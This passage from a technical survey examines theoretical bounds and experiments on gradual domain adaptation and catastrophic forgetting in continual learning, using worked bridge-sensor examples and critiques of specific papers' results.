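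2/(1 − ρR) × previous loss + α* + sampling error,

where 1/R is the margin the classifier tries to keep, ρ is the largest distance that any input has to move, and α* is the smallest loss attainable on the new distribution. The loss ranges from 0 to 1 and is zero only for correct answers outside the margin. The step ρ must be smaller than the margin.

This bound multiplies the loss by a factor at each step, so it grows exponentially with the number of steps. The factor is at least 2 even for tiny steps, so a source loss of 0.001 gives a vacuous bound after nine steps. Kumar and colleagues construct sequences in which the loss itself grows exponentially, doubling every two steps even with unlimited unlabelled data. But if the source loss is zero and a classifier with the required margin exists at every step, the bound stays at zero for any number of steps.

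Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, obtained a bound that grows only linearly. They bound the change in a classifier's error between neighbouring distributions by the distance between them, and then treat the whole sequence as one online learning problem. With T steps of average size Δ and n inputs per step, the bound is the source error plus terms of order

TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT),

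up to logarithms. This is compatible with the exponential example, because that example uses steps that are large compared with the margin, and the linear bound adds a large penalty for each of them.

Either bound can be the smaller one. If each step adds 0.01 and the source loss is 0.001, the linear bound is about 0.1 after ten steps, when the exponential bound is already vacuous. If the source loss is instead zero and data is unlimited, the exponential bound stays at zero while the linear bound becomes vacuous after 100 steps. The linear bound includes the total distance travelled, so it is smaller for shorter paths from source to target, and the later paper *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) uses this to choose the intermediate data.

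The choice of distance matters too. Another path from the old portraits to the new ones replaces a few more old photographs with new ones at each step. Each step is small in total variation, but every replaced photograph changes completely. Kumar and colleagues found that gradual self-training did not help along such a path.

### Forgetting as transfer to the past

A bound on forgetting is a transfer bound with the new data as the source and the old tasks as the target.

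*Task-Free Continual Learning via Online Discrepancy Distance Learning* (Ye and Bors, 2022) applies Mansour and colleagues' four-term bound to a learner that keeps a small memory of examples. The memory is the source, and all the data seen so far are the target. The bound limits the average risk on the target. Its distance term is the discrepancy between the memory and the target, plus an allowance for estimating it from samples. The other terms are the learned predictor's loss relative to the best predictor for the memory, the risk of the best predictor for the target, and the loss between these two best predictors.

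Replay changes the distance term directly. Suppose half the bridge's records came from calm days and half from storms. If the memory contains only storm records, the discrepancy is 198. If it is a fair sample of the past, the discrepancy comes only from chance variation in the sample, but for squared loss this can still be large. With 100 calm and 100 storm records in memory, a new calculation gives a discrepancy of about 120. The bound is then vacuous, because always predicting zero has an average excess risk of only 50.5 over the two kinds of weather. Least squares fitted to the same 200 records has an average excess risk of about 0.06.

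Ye and Bors also use the discrepancy to decide when to add a new component to the network. It is useful for this even when the bound is vacuous, because the decision depends on how the discrepancy changes as new data arrive.

### A distance averaged over likely predictors

Friedman and Meir (2024), in *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning*, replaced the supremum with an average. As in other PAC-Bayes bounds, the learner returns a probability distribution over predictors. Training on a new task changes this distribution from Q_old to Q_new. For m new examples and losses between 0 and K, with probability at least 1 − δ,

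old-task risk ≤ new-task training loss + KL/λ + D + λK²/8m + ln(1/δ)/λ.

KL is the KL divergence of Q_new from Q_old, and measures how far training has moved the learner. The last two terms are sampling error, and λ is a positive number chosen in advance. The distance between the tasks enters through the *domain disagreement*,

D = (1/λ) ln E[ e^(λ(old risk − new risk)) ],

where the average E is over predictors drawn from Q_old.

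For example, suppose that after the old task the learner puts 90% of its probability on predictor A and 10% on predictor B. A is never wrong on the old task and always wrong on the new one. B is wrong 50% of the time on the old task and 47.7% on the new one. With λ = 100 and plenty of data, training on the new task moves almost all the probability to B. The new-task loss is then 0.477, KL/λ is 0.023 and D is almost zero. The bound is 0.5, which equals the true risk on the old task.

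Before training on the new task, the risk on the old one was only 0.05, so forgetting is 0.45. This contradicts one of the paper's corollaries, which limits expected forgetting to 2D plus a sampling term whenever D is small. The proof assumes that a small D makes the average risks on the old and new tasks similar. But D is large only if some predictors do worse on the old task than on the new one, so it can be small even though A does much better on the old task. The main bound is unaffected.

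Peng and colleagues include this bound among those that grow linearly with the distance between tasks, and so with s² for scaled Gaussians. That is true of the bound by Ye and Bors, but D need not grow in this way. Suppose the engineer trains on 10,000 storm records and then on calm days, and that Q_old is a narrow Gaussian around β with the spread that least squares would have. For λ = 1,000, D is about 0.001, compared with a discrepancy of 396. If the calm days come first, D is negative. (Squared loss is unbounded, so the theorem would need an extra condition, and in the first case D becomes infinite once λ exceeds about 5,000.)

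Friedman and Meir also relate forgetting to forward transfer, assuming unlimited data from both tasks and a learner that reweights predictors exponentially by their training loss. If an untrained model does equally well on both tasks, the final risk on the old task is at most the old model's risk on the new task before training on it, so good forward transfer guarantees a low risk on the old task.

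### When the bound on forgetting was tight

Friedman and Meir trained networks on five sequences of tasks. Three used 100 tasks with ten Gaussian inputs each, where the label depends on which side of a line the first two inputs fall. The line stayed within 10 degrees of a fixed direction, turned by up to 10 degrees per task, or jumped by 90 degrees halfway through. The other two sequences had 80 tasks each, made from handwritten digits. Each task had its own output layer. The results for their own training method, in per cent, are:

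| Sequence | Loss on old tasks | Bound | Forgetting | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar lines | 3.2 | 5.3 | −11.5 | −9.4 |
| Gradual turn | 2.8 | 4.8 | −10.6 | −8.6 |
| Jump of 90 degrees | 10.2 | 12.0 | −7.4 | −5.6 |
| Digits with shuffled pixels | 21.2 | 22.8 | −6.9 | −5.2 |
| Digits split into two groups | 18.4 | 21.9 | −10.2 | −6.8 |

The bounds are within four percentage points of the measured values. Forgetting is negative because the networks performed better on old tasks at the end than just after learning them. Friedman and Meir attribute this to improvements in the layers shared by all tasks. In the sequence with the jump, the bound on forgetting rose sharply when the line changed direction, although the input distribution stayed the same.

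However, calculating D requires the risk on the old tasks, which Friedman and Meir measured on separate test data. They also used very small values of λ, such as 0.01 for the Gaussian tasks. At that value, for losses between 0 and 1, D differs from the plain average of old risk minus new risk by at most 0.005. The bound is therefore close to the measured loss on old tasks just before the last task, plus the change in loss on the last task and a penalty for how far the network moved. It limits the damage that one more task can do, but a learner would need old test data to calculate it, and could use that data to measure forgetting directly.

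### Penalising movement of the solution

A bound can also avoid comparing the data at all. Pentina, Sharmanska and Lampert (2014), in *Curriculum Learning of Multiple Tasks*, study linear classifiers that learn tasks in sequence, each starting from the weights of the one before. Half the average error over n tasks is at most the average over tasks of

margin loss + |w_i − w_(i−1)|² / (2√m),

plus sampling terms, the largest of which is usually (ln n)/√m. Here w_i is the weight vector for task i, m is the number of examples per task, and the margin loss is small when the training examples lie far on the correct side of the boundary.

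If the weather on the bridge changes, the same classifier remains best for predicting whether the deck moves up or down. The weights don't have to change, so the penalty is zero however large the readings become. If a technician reverses every gauge, the weights have to change from w to −w. For weights of length 10 and 10,000 examples per task, the penalty is 2 for that task, or an average of 0.02 per task if this happens once in 100 tasks.

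This bound does not cover forgetting, because the learner keeps a separate weight vector for each task. It also requires labels from every task. Pentina and colleagues use it to choose the order of the tasks, always picking the remaining task with the lowest sum of margin loss and movement penalty. One of their experiments had five tasks, each of which was to recognise an animal in photographs, with 42 training images per task. At 95% confidence, the sampling terms alone put the error bound above 0.7, higher than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The bound could still rank possible next tasks, because these terms are the same for every order.

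### Replay bounds without a distance

Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning*, bound the gap between the average risk over all tasks and the training loss on the new data and stored examples together. With b stored and n new examples, the gap is supposedly at most

√( 2σ²I / (b + n) ),

where σ limits the spread of the loss and I is the *mutual information* between the learned weights and the training data, a measure of how much the weights reveal about the data. No distance between tasks appears. Wen and colleagues conclude that the smallest buffer, a single old example, gives the tightest bound.

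This result is wrong for small buffers. Suppose two tasks give opposite labels to the same inputs, and a learner ignores its data and always returns the predictor that is right on the new task. The mutual information between the data and the predictor is zero, so the bound on the gap between training loss and average risk is also zero. But with one stored example and 1,000 new ones, the training loss is about 0.001, while the average risk over the two tasks is ½. The error comes from treating the training loss as an unbiased estimate of the loss over all tasks. To make it unbiased, the stored example would need 1,000 times the weight of each new one, because it represents a whole task.

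If the learner replays all its old data, the weights are correct and the bound holds. The bound needs no distance term because the learner has labelled examples from every task, as in multi-task learning. A single stored example is not enough to replace this data.

### More tasks and more data

The bounds respond differently to longer sequences and larger samples:

| Bound | With more tasks or steps | With unlimited data per task |
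|---|---|---|
| Drift, one example per step | Improves until the best window is full, then stays level | Does not apply. The error levels off at order (dΔ)^(1/3) |
| Kumar and colleagues | At least doubles with each step | Zero only if the source loss is zero |
| Wang, Li and Zhao | Grows linearly | Source error plus total distance remain |
| Ye and Bors | Can worsen, as a fixed memory has to represent more tasks | With unlimited memory too, errors of the best predictors remain |
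| Friedman and Meir, general | Depends on the average disagreement with old tasks | New-task loss and disagreement remain |
| Friedman and Meir, correlated tasks | Does not change | Risk of an untrained model remains, or zero under a stronger condition |
| Pentina and colleagues | Sampling term grows as ln n | Twice the margin loss remains |
| Wen and colleagues, full replay | Improves if the mutual information grows more slowly than the data | Zero if the mutual information grows more slowly than the data |

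For correlated tasks, Friedman and Meir assume that predictors with a low loss on one task tend to have a low loss on the others taken together. The bound then doesn't depend on the number or order of the tasks. In its basic form, though, it only guarantees that the learner does about as well as an untrained model, which may have an error of 50% on a yes-or-no question.

Chakraborty and Raghavan (2025), in *On Understanding of the Dynamics of Model Capacity in Continual Learning*, argue that decline is unavoidable. They prove that, even with replay, a cumulative measure of loss grows without limit if each task differs from the last by at least a fixed amount. But their measure adds up losses over tasks, so it can grow while the average loss stays the same. The theorem also assumes that the loss always responds to changes in the weights and in the data by at least a fixed amount. This assumption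 fails in the bridge example, where the true rule β has a risk of 1 in any weather and small changes to its coefficients have no first-order effect on that risk.

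## How forgetting varies with task similarity in exact results and experiments (2020 to 2026)

In some linear models we can calculate forgetting exactly, and it often rises and then falls as tasks become less alike. Experiments on neural networks have found the same pattern, though it depends on the number of parameters and on when forgetting is measured. Continual-learning bounds that add a term for the distance between tasks suggest instead that forgetting grows steadily as tasks become less alike.

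### Two tasks in a plane

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear learner with more coefficients than any one task can determine. The data have no noise, and one set of coefficients fits every task. The learner trains on each task until it fits that task exactly, without replaying earlier data. In the simplest case, the inputs are readings from two gauges on a bridge, and the two tasks are traffic and wind. Traffic always produces the same pair of readings, a vector x₁ of length 1, and wind always produces x₂, also of length 1, at an angle θ to x₁. The true coefficients β have length at most 1, and the learner starts from zero.

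The rules that fit traffic exactly form a line through β, perpendicular to x₁. Gradient descent changes the coefficients only in the direction of the inputs, so it ends at the nearest point on that line. Training on a task therefore *projects* the error in the coefficients onto the line perpendicular to that task's inputs. If the learner trains on traffic and then on wind, forgetting follows in three steps:

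1. After training on traffic, the error is perpendicular to x₁ and has length at most 1. Its length is exactly 1 if β has length 1 and is itself perpendicular to x₁.
2. Training on wind projects this error onto the line perpendicular to x₂. The two lines meet at the angle θ, so the length shrinks to at most cos θ.
3. The loss on traffic is the square of the remaining error's component along x₁, and this component is at most cos θ sin θ.

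Worst-case forgetting is therefore sin²θ cos²θ. (Evron and colleagues average the loss over both tasks, which halves this value.) The factor sin²θ is the loss on wind before the learner trains on it, so it measures how much the learner still has to change. The factor cos²θ measures how much of that change carries over to traffic. Forgetting is zero when the two directions are the same, because there is nothing left to learn, and when they are at right angles, because nothing carries over.

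The table gives worst-case values. The discrepancy, which is 4 sin θ here, is a new calculation.

| Angle | Discrepancy | Loss on wind before training on it | Forgetting of traffic | The same after ten rounds of both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| 45° | 2.83 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.000001 |
| 80° | 3.94 | 0.97 | 0.029 | almost 0 |
| 90° | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

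The discrepancy rises until 90°, where there is no forgetting. The distance bound is vacuous beyond about 14.5° because it exceeds 1, the largest loss possible when always predicting zero.

A tighter distance would not fix this. Among all the rules that fit wind exactly, the worst has a loss of 4 sin²θ on traffic, which also rises as θ increases to 90°. Gradient descent avoids that rule because it starts from coefficients that already fit traffic and makes the smallest change that fits wind. A bound that uses only the final loss on the new task and the two distributions must hold for learners with any starting coefficients, including learners never trained on traffic.

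Rescaling the new task doesn't change the coefficients the learner finds here. If a storm makes the wind readings ten times as large and the deck moves ten times as far, both sides of the equation for w grow tenfold, so the same coefficients still solve it. At 45°, forgetting stays at 0.25 while the discrepancy rises from 2.8 to 398. The growth with s² that Peng and colleagues criticise in distance bounds is therefore an artefact in this case. This holds only if the learner fits the new task exactly. If training stops early, larger readings produce larger gradient steps and move the coefficients further.

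### Long sequences and repeated tasks

A model can forget its earliest tasks even when neighbouring tasks are similar. Suppose the direction of the inputs turns by 1° per task, for a total of 90°. Each projection shortens the error by a factor of cos 1°, so after 90 steps its length is still 0.986 and it points along the first task's inputs. The loss on the first task is then 0.97, whereas a direct jump of 90° would have caused no forgetting. Evron and colleagues use a similar construction, with most tasks close to the first, to prove that the average loss over all earlier tasks can come arbitrarily close to 1.

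Repeating the tasks reduces forgetting, but it also changes the angle at which forgetting is worst. Each round shrinks the error by a factor that depends on the angle between the tasks, and the error hardly shrinks when they are nearly parallel. After ten rounds of traffic and wind, forgetting is worst at about 13° instead of 45°. For tasks drawn at random from a fixed collection, Evron and colleagues prove that expected forgetting after k draws is at most 9(d − r)/k, where d is the number of coefficients and r is the average number of directions that a task's data cover.

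### Early experiments with neural networks

Experiments had already suggested that tasks of intermediate similarity cause the most forgetting. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and got two results that seemed to conflict:

- A network first learned to tell two animals apart, such as deer and dogs. It forgot less if it then learned two other animals than if it learned two vehicles.
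- A network first learned four classes, such as deer, dogs, ships and trucks. When it then learned two other animals, it generally forgot the first animals more than the vehicles.

Their explanation is that similarity depends on both the images and how the network represents them. A network trained only on animals has not learned to represent vehicles differently from animals, so even a vehicle task interferes with what it has learned. The network with four classes has learned to separate the two groups, so training on animals has less effect on its answers for vehicles.

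Ramasesh and colleagues varied similarity continuously by blending the images and labels of the new task with those of the old one. Forgetting was worst for intermediate blends. They also analysed a simplified network in which only the last layer learns the new task. The change in its output for an old image is at most proportional to the overlap between old and new features times the size of the loss gradients on the new task. These two factors correspond to cos θ and sin θ in the plane.

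Much of the information the networks appeared to forget was still present in their activations. Learning five new classes reduced a ResNet's accuracy on five old ones from 77% to 59%, but a linear classifier trained on the network's internal activations reached 76%. For a DenseNet, accuracy fell from 87% to 48%, and the linear classifier reached 80%.

*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) controlled task similarity exactly. Each task's labels came from its own "teacher" network with one hidden neuron, and a "student" network with two hidden neurons was trained on one teacher and then the other. The student had a separate output layer for each task and enough capacity to learn both. All inputs came from the same Gaussian distribution, so any distance between the tasks' input distributions was zero. Similarity was the cosine of the angle between the teachers'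 weights.

The equations derived for the student's error closely matched simulations with 10,000 inputs. Forgetting was again greatest at intermediate similarity. With identical teachers, the student's error on the old task jumped just after the switch but then recovered. With teachers at right angles, the error stayed flat at first and rose later. An experimenter who measured too early could therefore conclude that identical tasks interfere more than unrelated ones.

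### The number of parameters

In *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) found that the hump appears only in models with many more parameters than the data require. In their linear model, the new task has the same labels as the old one, but a random rotation mixes a share α of the input dimensions. The worst-case expected forgetting has an exact formula. The table gives its values for large models as multiples of the loss from always predicting zero.

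| Share of dimensions rotated | As many parameters as directions in the data | 10 times as many | 100 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.12 | 0.010 |

With just enough parameters, forgetting is 2α, so it rises steadily as the tasks become less similar. As the number of parameters grows without limit, it approaches α²(1 − α)², which peaks at 1/16 when half the dimensions change.

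The steady rise is consistent with the result for two tasks in a plane, because the angle is fixed in that result and random here. In two dimensions, a random direction makes an average angle of about 45° with a given line, which is the worst case for forgetting. In thousands of dimensions, the angle is almost always close to 90°, so a complete rotation barely affects the old task.

Goldfarb and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits by shuffling the pixels in a central square of each 28 × 28 image. A network with 400 hidden neurons forgot most when the square was roughly 16 to 24 pixels wide. With 20 neurons, which were still enough to fit the training data, this peak was weaker, and shuffling the whole image caused about as much forgetting as shuffling part of it.

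In *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (Lin, Ju and colleagues, 2023), the inputs of every task follow the same Gaussian distribution and only the true coefficients differ. If there are more examples than parameters, each new task overwrites the last, and forgetting is the average squared distance between the final task's true rule and the earlier ones. With more parameters than examples, two tasks and no noise, it is

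(1 − r)|β₁ − β₂|² − r(1 − r)|β₁|²,

where β₁ and β₂ are the true rules and r is 1 minus the number of examples per parameter. Suppose both rules have length 1 and there are two parameters per example. Forgetting is then −0.25 for identical rules, 0.75 for unrelated ones and 1.75 for opposite ones. It is negative for identical rules because the new data improve the old task. There is no hump here, even with many parameters, because both tasks have inputs in every direction and only the rule changes.

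According to this formula, forgetting also disappears as the number of parameters grows. But with so many parameters, the learner's error on new data from the old task is almost as large just after learning it as if it always predicted zero, so it has almost nothing to forget. Goldfarb and colleagues criticise the theoretical model for this and instead measure forgetting on the training examples, which the learner fits exactly however many parameters it has.

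With four tasks, Lin and colleagues find that making the first two less similar can reduce average forgetting. They present this as holding generally when the features of tasks 1 and 2 are unrelated to those of tasks 3 and 4, but by their formula it holds only with fewer than about 2.6 parameters per example. Forgetting can fall because it is measured from the error just after learning a task. If task 1 differs from task 2, the learner does worse on task 2 from the start, so its error there has less room to rise later. The final error averaged over all tasks still rises whenever any two tasks become less similar.

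Their experiments with a convolutional network are consistent with this. Each task was to decide whether a handwritten digit belonged to a chosen set. With two tasks, forgetting fell as the sets shared more digits, but with four tasks it rose as the first two sets shared more digits. When two sets had no digits in common, the new task required the opposite answer for every image.

### Gradient descent on networks: theory since 2025

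Linear models leave out much of what happens when a network learns. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar, 2026; first released in October 2025) proves explicit bounds for networks with one hidden layer. Each task is to classify points from four noisy clusters that no straight line can separate. The cluster centres of different tasks are always at right angles, so the theory does not show how forgetting varies with similarity.

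In the plane, tasks at right angles cause no forgetting. The bounds for networks are not zero, but shrink with more examples and neurons. For K tasks with d inputs, on the order of d²K examples per task, d⁸K⁴ neurons and d² training steps are enough. With ten inputs and five tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 500 examples but about 60 billion neurons, so the theorem is of little use for networks of ordinary size. In the experiments, however, larger data sets for later tasks reduced forgetting of earlier ones, as predicted.

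The theory also addresses an old disagreement over whether width reduces forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues found that networks with up to ten times as many parameters forgot roughly as much as smaller ones, while other researchers had reported that wider networks forget less. Taheri and colleagues confirm that width helps, but their result covers networks whose training stops early, before the weights have moved far.

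### Learning the new task is a different question

Similarity can help a learner with a new task and still make it forget an old one. In the plane, the loss on wind before training on it rises steadily with the angle, from 0 to 1, while forgetting rises and then falls. At 80°, the traffic rule is almost useless for predicting wind, but learning wind causes little forgetting of traffic.

In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the effect of task similarity on learning the new task changed over time. Just after the switch, students learned faster if their two teachers were similar. Later the order reversed, and only students whose teachers were nearly at right angles learned the new task almost perfectly. The others got stuck at a higher error. A student with random initial weights would have learned the same task without difficulty, so what the stuck students had learned from the old teacher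 held them back.

They then varied the similarity of the features and the similarity of the output weights separately in wide networks. The initial speed of learning the new task depended roughly on the sum of the two similarities. For a given sum, forgetting was worst when the two were about equal. A single number for the distance between tasks would not capture this difference.

For linear models, Lin and colleagues calculate how each old task affects the error on a new one. The squared distance between the two tasks' rules has full weight for the most recent old task, and is multiplied by another factor of r for each step further back. They used this result to make an existing continual-learning method rely more on recent tasks. On Split CIFAR-100, a sequence of photograph-recognition tasks, final accuracy rose slightly, from 74.5% to 75.3%, and forgetting fell.

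### What predicts forgetting in language models

Fine-tuning a language model on a new task can damage its existing skills. The distance between old and new data is hard to calculate because the old data include most of what the model has learned. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a predictor of forgetting that can be calculated from the new task alone.

They compared two ways of fine-tuning on the same prompts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and tested its old skills on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old skills almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning damaged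 them substantially. No measure of distance between the old and new inputs could explain this difference, because both methods used the same new inputs.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's, averaged over inputs from the new task. It measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour. The comparison with other measures used a small network pretrained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned to tell even digits from odd ones. The network could answer with any digit of the right parity, so many different sets of answers were equally correct. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting of the clothing task each measure explained.

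| Measure of change | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the original model's answers | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, averaged over the new model's answers | 0.93 |
| Total variation between answers | 0.80 |
| Change in weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates.

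Their strongest evidence comes from changing the answers used in supervised fine-tuning. Training on the correct answers with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original network caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training on the answers of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's results. The choice of answers therefore seems to matter more than the training algorithm.

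Reinforcement learning stays close to the original model because it reweights answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and two correct ones 30% and 10% of the time. Keeping only its correct answers gives them probabilities of 75% and 25%, with a KL divergence of 0.92 from the original. Training on a supervised data set that always uses the rarer correct answer leads to a divergence of 2.3. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the fully correct model with the smallest divergence. However, the theorem uses a divergence averaged over the new model's answers, while the measure that best predicted forgetting is averaged over the original model's answers. In this example, that measure would be infinite for both data sets, because both give the wrong answer zero probability.

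A later study, *Retaining by Doing* (2025), also reports that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting and changes the model less, but it found a weaker relationship between KL divergence and forgetting. Across all its models, methods and data sets, the correlation was 0.52, so KL divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Between two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

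The linear example suggests one reason the relationship might weaken across different tasks. If the labels have Gaussian noise of variance 1, the KL divergence between the predictions for wind before and after training on it is ½ sin²θ in the worst case. This is 0.015 at 10° and 0.48 at 80°, although forgetting is the same at both angles. The divergence measures how much the model changes on the new task, but not how much of that change carries over to the old one. It may therefore be better at ranking ways of training on one new task than at predicting which new tasks will cause the most forgetting.

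## Assuming one predictor for all tasks and inputs that are transformed copies (2023 to 2026)

The exact results on forgetting cover only a few simple models. For more general predictors, two papers removed the distance between tasks from continual-learning bounds by assuming that one predictor is the best on every task. Under this assumption, even large differences between the tasks' inputs do no harm by themselves, because the best predictor stays the same.

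### A predictor that is best on every task

*The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) assumes that at least one setting of a model's parameters minimises the risk on every task. After the first task, the learner keeps every setting that minimises the loss, instead of just one. After each later task, it keeps only those that also minimise the new task's loss.

In the earlier example with traffic and wind, only the true coefficients fit both tasks, so this learner finds them and forgets nothing, while gradient descent's forgetting can be 0.25 when the inputs are at 45°. For linear rules, the learner only has to store one solution and the directions in which that solution can still move, but nobody knows how to compute the set exactly for neural networks.

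Suppose there are T tasks with m examples each, and the model has p parameters. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk on every task is at most of order

MB √( p ln(m) ln(pT/δ) / m ),

where B limits the size of the parameters and M limits how steeply the loss changes with them. The bound contains no distance and goes to zero with more data. It grows with the logarithm of T because it has to hold for all T tasks at once. The proof bounds the gap between training loss and risk separately for each task. It lets each of these bounds fail with probability δ/T, so that the probability of any failure is at most δ. This costs little. With ten parameters and δ = 0.05, going from one task to 1,000 raises the bound by about half.

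With noisy labels, the training losses of two tasks rarely have the same minimiser, even if their risks do. Without a shared minimiser, the learner would keep its fit to the first task and learn nothing from the second. Peng, Giampouras and Vidal therefore also prove the same guarantee for a relaxed version, which lets the training loss on each earlier task exceed its minimum by the sampling error. Their guarantee for replay is weaker, because it limits only the sum of the risks over all tasks.

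If the tasks have no common minimiser, the original learner keeps a solution to the first task. After the technician changed the units on the bridge, it would keep the old coefficients, and its risk would be about 82 however many new records it received.

### Inputs computed from earlier inputs

Peng and Vidal returned to the problem in 2026 with Tadipatri, Xu and Eaton. Peng and colleagues found it counterintuitive that learning more tasks should weaken the guarantee for each of them, and proposed a model with more structure:

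y_t = f*(x_t) + noise, and x_t = g_t(x_1, …, x_(t−1)).

The first equation is the assumption that one true predictor f* gives the labels of every task. The second is the assumption that a fixed function g_t computes each input of task t from the corresponding inputs of earlier tasks. The learner doesn't know these functions and never estimates them. The motivating examples are rotated and permuted MNIST, two common benchmarks in which every task uses the same handwritten digits, rotated by some angle or with their pixels shuffled.

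The storm on the bridge fits this model because the readings are ten times as large but the steel responds as before. The change of units doesn't fit, because it changes the correct linear rule. The older theory of tasks related by transformations covers the change of units but not the storm. Rotated digits can fit both the model and the older theory if the rotations are limited, but a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so no single function can label both digits correctly.

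The theorems need four assumptions:

1. The first task's inputs and the noise are *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that large values are about as rare as under a Gaussian or rarer, and their coordinates are independent.
2. The hypothesis class has p bounded parameters and contains f*.
3. On every task, every other predictor in the class differs from f*, and the difference has a finite fourth moment.
4. Small changes in the parameters or in the first task's inputs have a limited effect on the predictions for every task.

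The first assumption, that coordinates are independent, excludes the motivating examples, because neighbouring pixels in an image are strongly correlated. This may not matter much, since the proof uses independence only to bound the size of the inputs and the noise.

The third assumption is more restrictive, because it means unlimited data from any one task would be enough to identify f*. The example with traffic and wind violates it, because many wrong rules fit traffic perfectly. The model therefore excludes the situation where earlier work found the most interesting patterns of forgetting.

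### How concentrated the errors are

The number of stored examples that the theorems require depends on a constant κ. For a predictor f, let D be the difference between its prediction and that of f*. Then

κ = sup √E[D⁴] / E[D²], over all predictors f ≠ f* in the class and all tasks with positive weight.

This ratio is close to 1 when a predictor makes errors of similar size on most inputs, and large when the predictor is wrong only on rare inputs, which a small sample may miss.

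For linear rules and Gaussian inputs, D is Gaussian too. If its variance is v, then E[D²] = v and E[D⁴] = 3v², so κ² = 3. Multiplying the inputs by 10¹⁰ changes v but not κ². The discrepancy would grow by a factor of about 10²⁰.

Peng and colleagues' claim that κ is at most a universal constant for sub-Gaussian data is not true for nonlinear predictors. Suppose there is one gauge and the class includes rules that match f* up to a reading of 5, then bend away from it in a straight line. By a new calculation, κ² is then about 19 million on calm days, so the theorem requires tens of millions of stored calm-weather records. Readings above 5 are so rare in calm weather that a smaller sample might contain none. A few labelled storm records would reveal the bend, but the theorem still requires enough examples from every task because κ is a supremum over tasks.

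### The replay bound for ten tasks

In the first theorem, the learner minimises a weighted sum of the training losses on the stored examples. Task t has n_t stored examples and a weight w_t chosen in advance. If every n_t is at least of order κ²(p ln T + ln(1/δ)), then with probability at least 1 − δ the weighted average over tasks of the expected squared difference from f* is at most

(ν²(p + ln(1/δ)) + a power of σ) × max(w_t/n_t) / T,

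up to constants and logarithms. Here ν² measures the noise and σ the size of the first task's inputs. The logarithm of T has not disappeared, since it is still part of the required number of examples.

The table leaves out the first factor and compares equal weights with weights in proportion to the number of examples. (The paper describes the proportional weights as summing to 1, but they average 1.)

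| Examples of the ten tasks | Equal weights | Proportional weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of each | 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 |
| 1,000 of each old task, 10,000 of the current one | 1/10,000 | 1/19,000 |
| The same, but only 100 of one old task | 1/1,000 | 1/18,100 |

With equal weights, the task with the fewest examples determines the bound. Proportional weights use all the data but also change what the bound measures. In the second row, the current task accounts for 53% of the weighted error and each old task for only 5%.

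With either kind of weights, the guaranteed error bound for any particular old task with 1,000 examples is 1/1,000, which is the rate for learning that task from its own stored examples. Having ten tasks improves only the bound on the average error. In the first row, at most one task can have an error as large as 1/1,000, but the theorem doesn't show which one.

A thousand original inputs and their transformed copies can be as useful as 10,000 separate examples because each copy gets a new label with new noise. Suppose ten tasks on the bridge have exactly the same 1,000 inputs. If the noise is new each time, the engineer can average the ten labels for each input, and least squares has an excess risk of about 0.001. If the labels are copied along with the inputs, the nine extra tasks add no information and the excess risk stays at 0.01. The proof assumes independent noise, so it does not cover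 rotated and permuted MNIST, where the labels are copied and a mislabelled digit keeps its wrong label in every task.

### The proof, and where the scale enters

The proof for replay has four main steps:

1. The learned predictor's training loss is at most that of f*. Expanding the squares shows that the average squared difference between the two predictors on the stored inputs is at most twice the average product of that difference and the noise.
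2. The noise is independent of the inputs, so for a fixed predictor this product is rarely large compared with the squared difference itself. This gives an error of order 1/n instead of the 1/√n in the 2023 bound.
3. The average squared difference on the stored inputs must also reflect the average over all inputs. For a fixed predictor and n stored examples of each task, it is less than half the true average with probability at most e^(−n/8κ²). For linear rules and 1,000 examples, this is below 10⁻¹⁷.
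4. The learner chooses its predictor after seeing the data, so steps 2 and 3 have to hold for the whole class. The proof covers the class with a fine grid of predictors, checks every grid point, and uses the fourth assumption to limit the error in between.

Step 3 treats all copies of one original input as a single unit. These units are independent, so one inequality covers all the tasks together. The 2023 proof needed a separate inequality for each task, but in return it gave a guarantee for each one.

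Step 4 depends on the scale of the inputs. If the readings grow tenfold, the same change in a coefficient changes the predictions ten times as much, so the grid has to be finer. A grid that is k times finer in each of p parameters has k^p times as many points. The bound depends on the logarithm of this number, which grows only by p ln k. This is why Peng and colleagues describe their bounds as logarithmic in s. Even for a factor of 10¹⁰, the logarithm is only 23.

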